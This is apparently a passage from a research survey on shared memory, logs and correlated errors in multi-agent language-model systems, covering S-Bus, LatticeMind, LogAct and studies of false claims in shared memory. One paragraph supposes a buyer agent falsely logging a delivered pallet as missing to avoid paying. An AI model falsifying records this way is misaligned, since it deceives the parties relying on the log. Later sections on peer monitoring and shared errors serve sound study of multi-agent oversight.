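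In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a server records which version of each shared item an agent has read. If any of those items has changed by the time the agent saves its work, the server rejects the work, and the agent has to read the new version and try again.

Khan tested this with four agents planning a data system. Each agent wrote one part of the plan and read all four parts. With the check turned off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated item. With it turned on, none of 638 did, which is expected because the check rejects exactly these saves. Khan did not measure whether relying on outdated items made the plans worse.

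The server can check only what it has seen an agent request. In another test, this covered 26.1% of the items agents referred to in a single step, partly because the agents also drew on text already in their contexts. A server record kept for a whole session covers much more.

The check did not help when all the agents wrote to the same item. A language model used as a judge flagged contradictions in 100% of the results, compared with 85.6% when each save replaced the one before. S-Bus had preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other.

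### Keeping both sides of a disagreement

Even agents with the latest version of every record can disagree about what is true. In *LatticeMind*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory that stores conflicting claims separately, with their evidence and a status: proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. Simple rules catch mechanical conflicts, such as two plans that need the same resource. If the rules cannot settle a conflict, a language model weighs the evidence. The losing claim stays in the memory, marked as contested or superseded.

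In the delivery example, such a memory could hold both the carrier's receipt and B's reading of the stock list. B would then know about the disagreement before deciding whether to pay.

Zhou and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 75 questions for which sources gave conflicting evidence. It answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single agent that read everything and 61% for a majority vote among agents. In a separate test of 50 questions, accuracy fell from 96% to 84% without the rules and to 82% without the language model's comparison.

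The results were less consistent on other tasks. LatticeMind did better than simply merging the agents' answers on three of four planning tests and worse on the fourth, but each test had only 10 to 15 examples. On records from real software projects, an ordinary summary scored 0.61 and the structured memory scored 0.51. A memory that favours the best-supported claim can confirm a false claim if the evidence for it looks stronger.

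### When a shared log works like a public signal

A shared log is a single record of events that all the agents involved can read. *AgileLog* (2026) describes the usual technical form as a durable, ordered sequence of records that programs can add to and read. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a log of this kind and requires the agent to record every action before carrying it out. Other agents with permission can read the log, which helps them spot duplicated or conflicting work. A team of six agents that used the logs this way completed 17% more work while processing 41% less text.

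The engineers behind these systems did not set out to test the theory of repeated games, so applying that theory to them is an inference. In principle, a shared log can turn private monitoring into public monitoring if it meets four conditions:

- Every agent can read all the entries that affect what the others will do.
- No agent can change or delete an entry.
- The agents have all read up to the same point before they act.
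- They base their actions on the log, even if their private notes differ.

Suppose B's mistaken entry about pallet 17 is in such a log. A knows the entry is wrong but also knows why B withheld the payment, so it can send the receipt or accept the penalty instead of retaliating.

Current systems often fall short of these conditions. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), multi-agent frameworks either share all memory, which can leak private information, or give each agent a store that the others cannot read. LogAct restricts access by type of entry, so two agents may see different parts of the same log. An agent may also fall behind in reading the log. The resulting disagreement ends when the agent catches up, but the effects can last much longer if the agents' strategies lack bounded recall.

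A false entry in a shared log can mislead everyone who relies on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had teams of six agents share a memory for six rounds of invented scenarios. Another agent then answered questions using only that memory. When the memory contained a false claim and nothing to contradict it, this agent repeated the claim in 97–99% of tests across four model families. The agent had no other information, so agents with evidence of their own might be harder to mislead.

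Li and colleagues also tested rules for deciding which claims to let into the memory. Agents often repeat what they have read there, which can make one source look like several. Rules that required two independent sources let in 12–31% of false claims but only 5–13% of true ones. When a rule accepted claims only from sources labelled as authoritative, the agent repeated false claims in 6–9% of tests, compared with 22–47% under other rules that still allowed it to answer. But this rule still lets in false claims that have an authoritative label.

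The effect of a false entry also depends on how many agents' observations the log contains. Suppose three agents each check whether a pallet has arrived, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If only one of them writes to the log, all three will rely on a false entry 10% of the time. If all three record what they saw, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The agents still share one record, which is more accurate because it keeps their observations separate.

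So far, the evidence from these systems concerns divergent records, not retaliation. Most of the agents belong to teams with a common goal. A lead agent that misses a conflict writes a worse report but doesn't punish a worker for leaving out a figure. CoAgent likewise relies on agents to follow its rules and repair their own work.

A supplier and a buyer have different interests, so B, the buyer, might log a delivered pallet as missing to avoid paying for it. An unalterable log would preserve that false entry. The lysine cartel had the same problem with its scorecard. S-Bus's record of what each agent has read is harder to fake because the server makes it, but it shows only what B read, not what was in the warehouse.

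### Errors shared by copies of one model

Many teams consist of copies of the same model, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) studies models that have to infer something hidden about a teammate, such as which convention it is following in a card game. The paper compares how often one copy is wrong with how often three copies are all wrong about the same teammate.

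| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies shared most of them. When one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini.

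*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for how much information a group of such agents provides. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, then n agents are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many agents join the group, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model on rough numerical estimates. Thirty such answers are worth only 1.10 independent ones.

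Using different models helps to a limited extent. In the same study, the correlation between different models was 0.591, so thirty of them would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, and that choosing models from different families did not remove their shared errors.

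Shared errors both help and hurt agents that monitor each other. The table shows the outcomes in the running example when both players cooperate and their errors are either independent or always coincide.

| | Independent errors | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player sees a false defection | 81% | 90% |
| Only one does | 18% | 0% |
| Both do | 1% | 10% |

If errors always coincided, both players would start punishing together, so grim trigger would be an equilibrium even though the signals are private. Its average payoff would be about 0.53, compared with 0.37 when both players see two signals with independent errors.

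However, agreement between copies is weak evidence that they are right. If two observers each report a false defection in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both do so in only 1% of cases, so asking a second observer is a good check. If the second observer is a copy of the first, both could be wrong in close to 10% of cases. A copy of the accuser would also be a poor arbitrator in Boyd and Mathew's model, because it would tend to repeat the accuser's mistake.

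It is also unclear how often errors would coincide when two copies watch each other. The studies above measured copies judging the same thing, but in a prisoner's dilemma each copy judges what the other did. Their errors might coincide if, for instance, both had written equally ambiguous delivery notes, but if only one note were ambiguous, it could mislead only the copy reading it.

Separate contexts make errors even less likely to coincide. Two copies may misread an ambiguous note in the same way, but a lost message or an incomplete summary can affect just one of them. A team of copies could therefore share mistakes that no member notices and also have private gaps that leave its members with different accounts.
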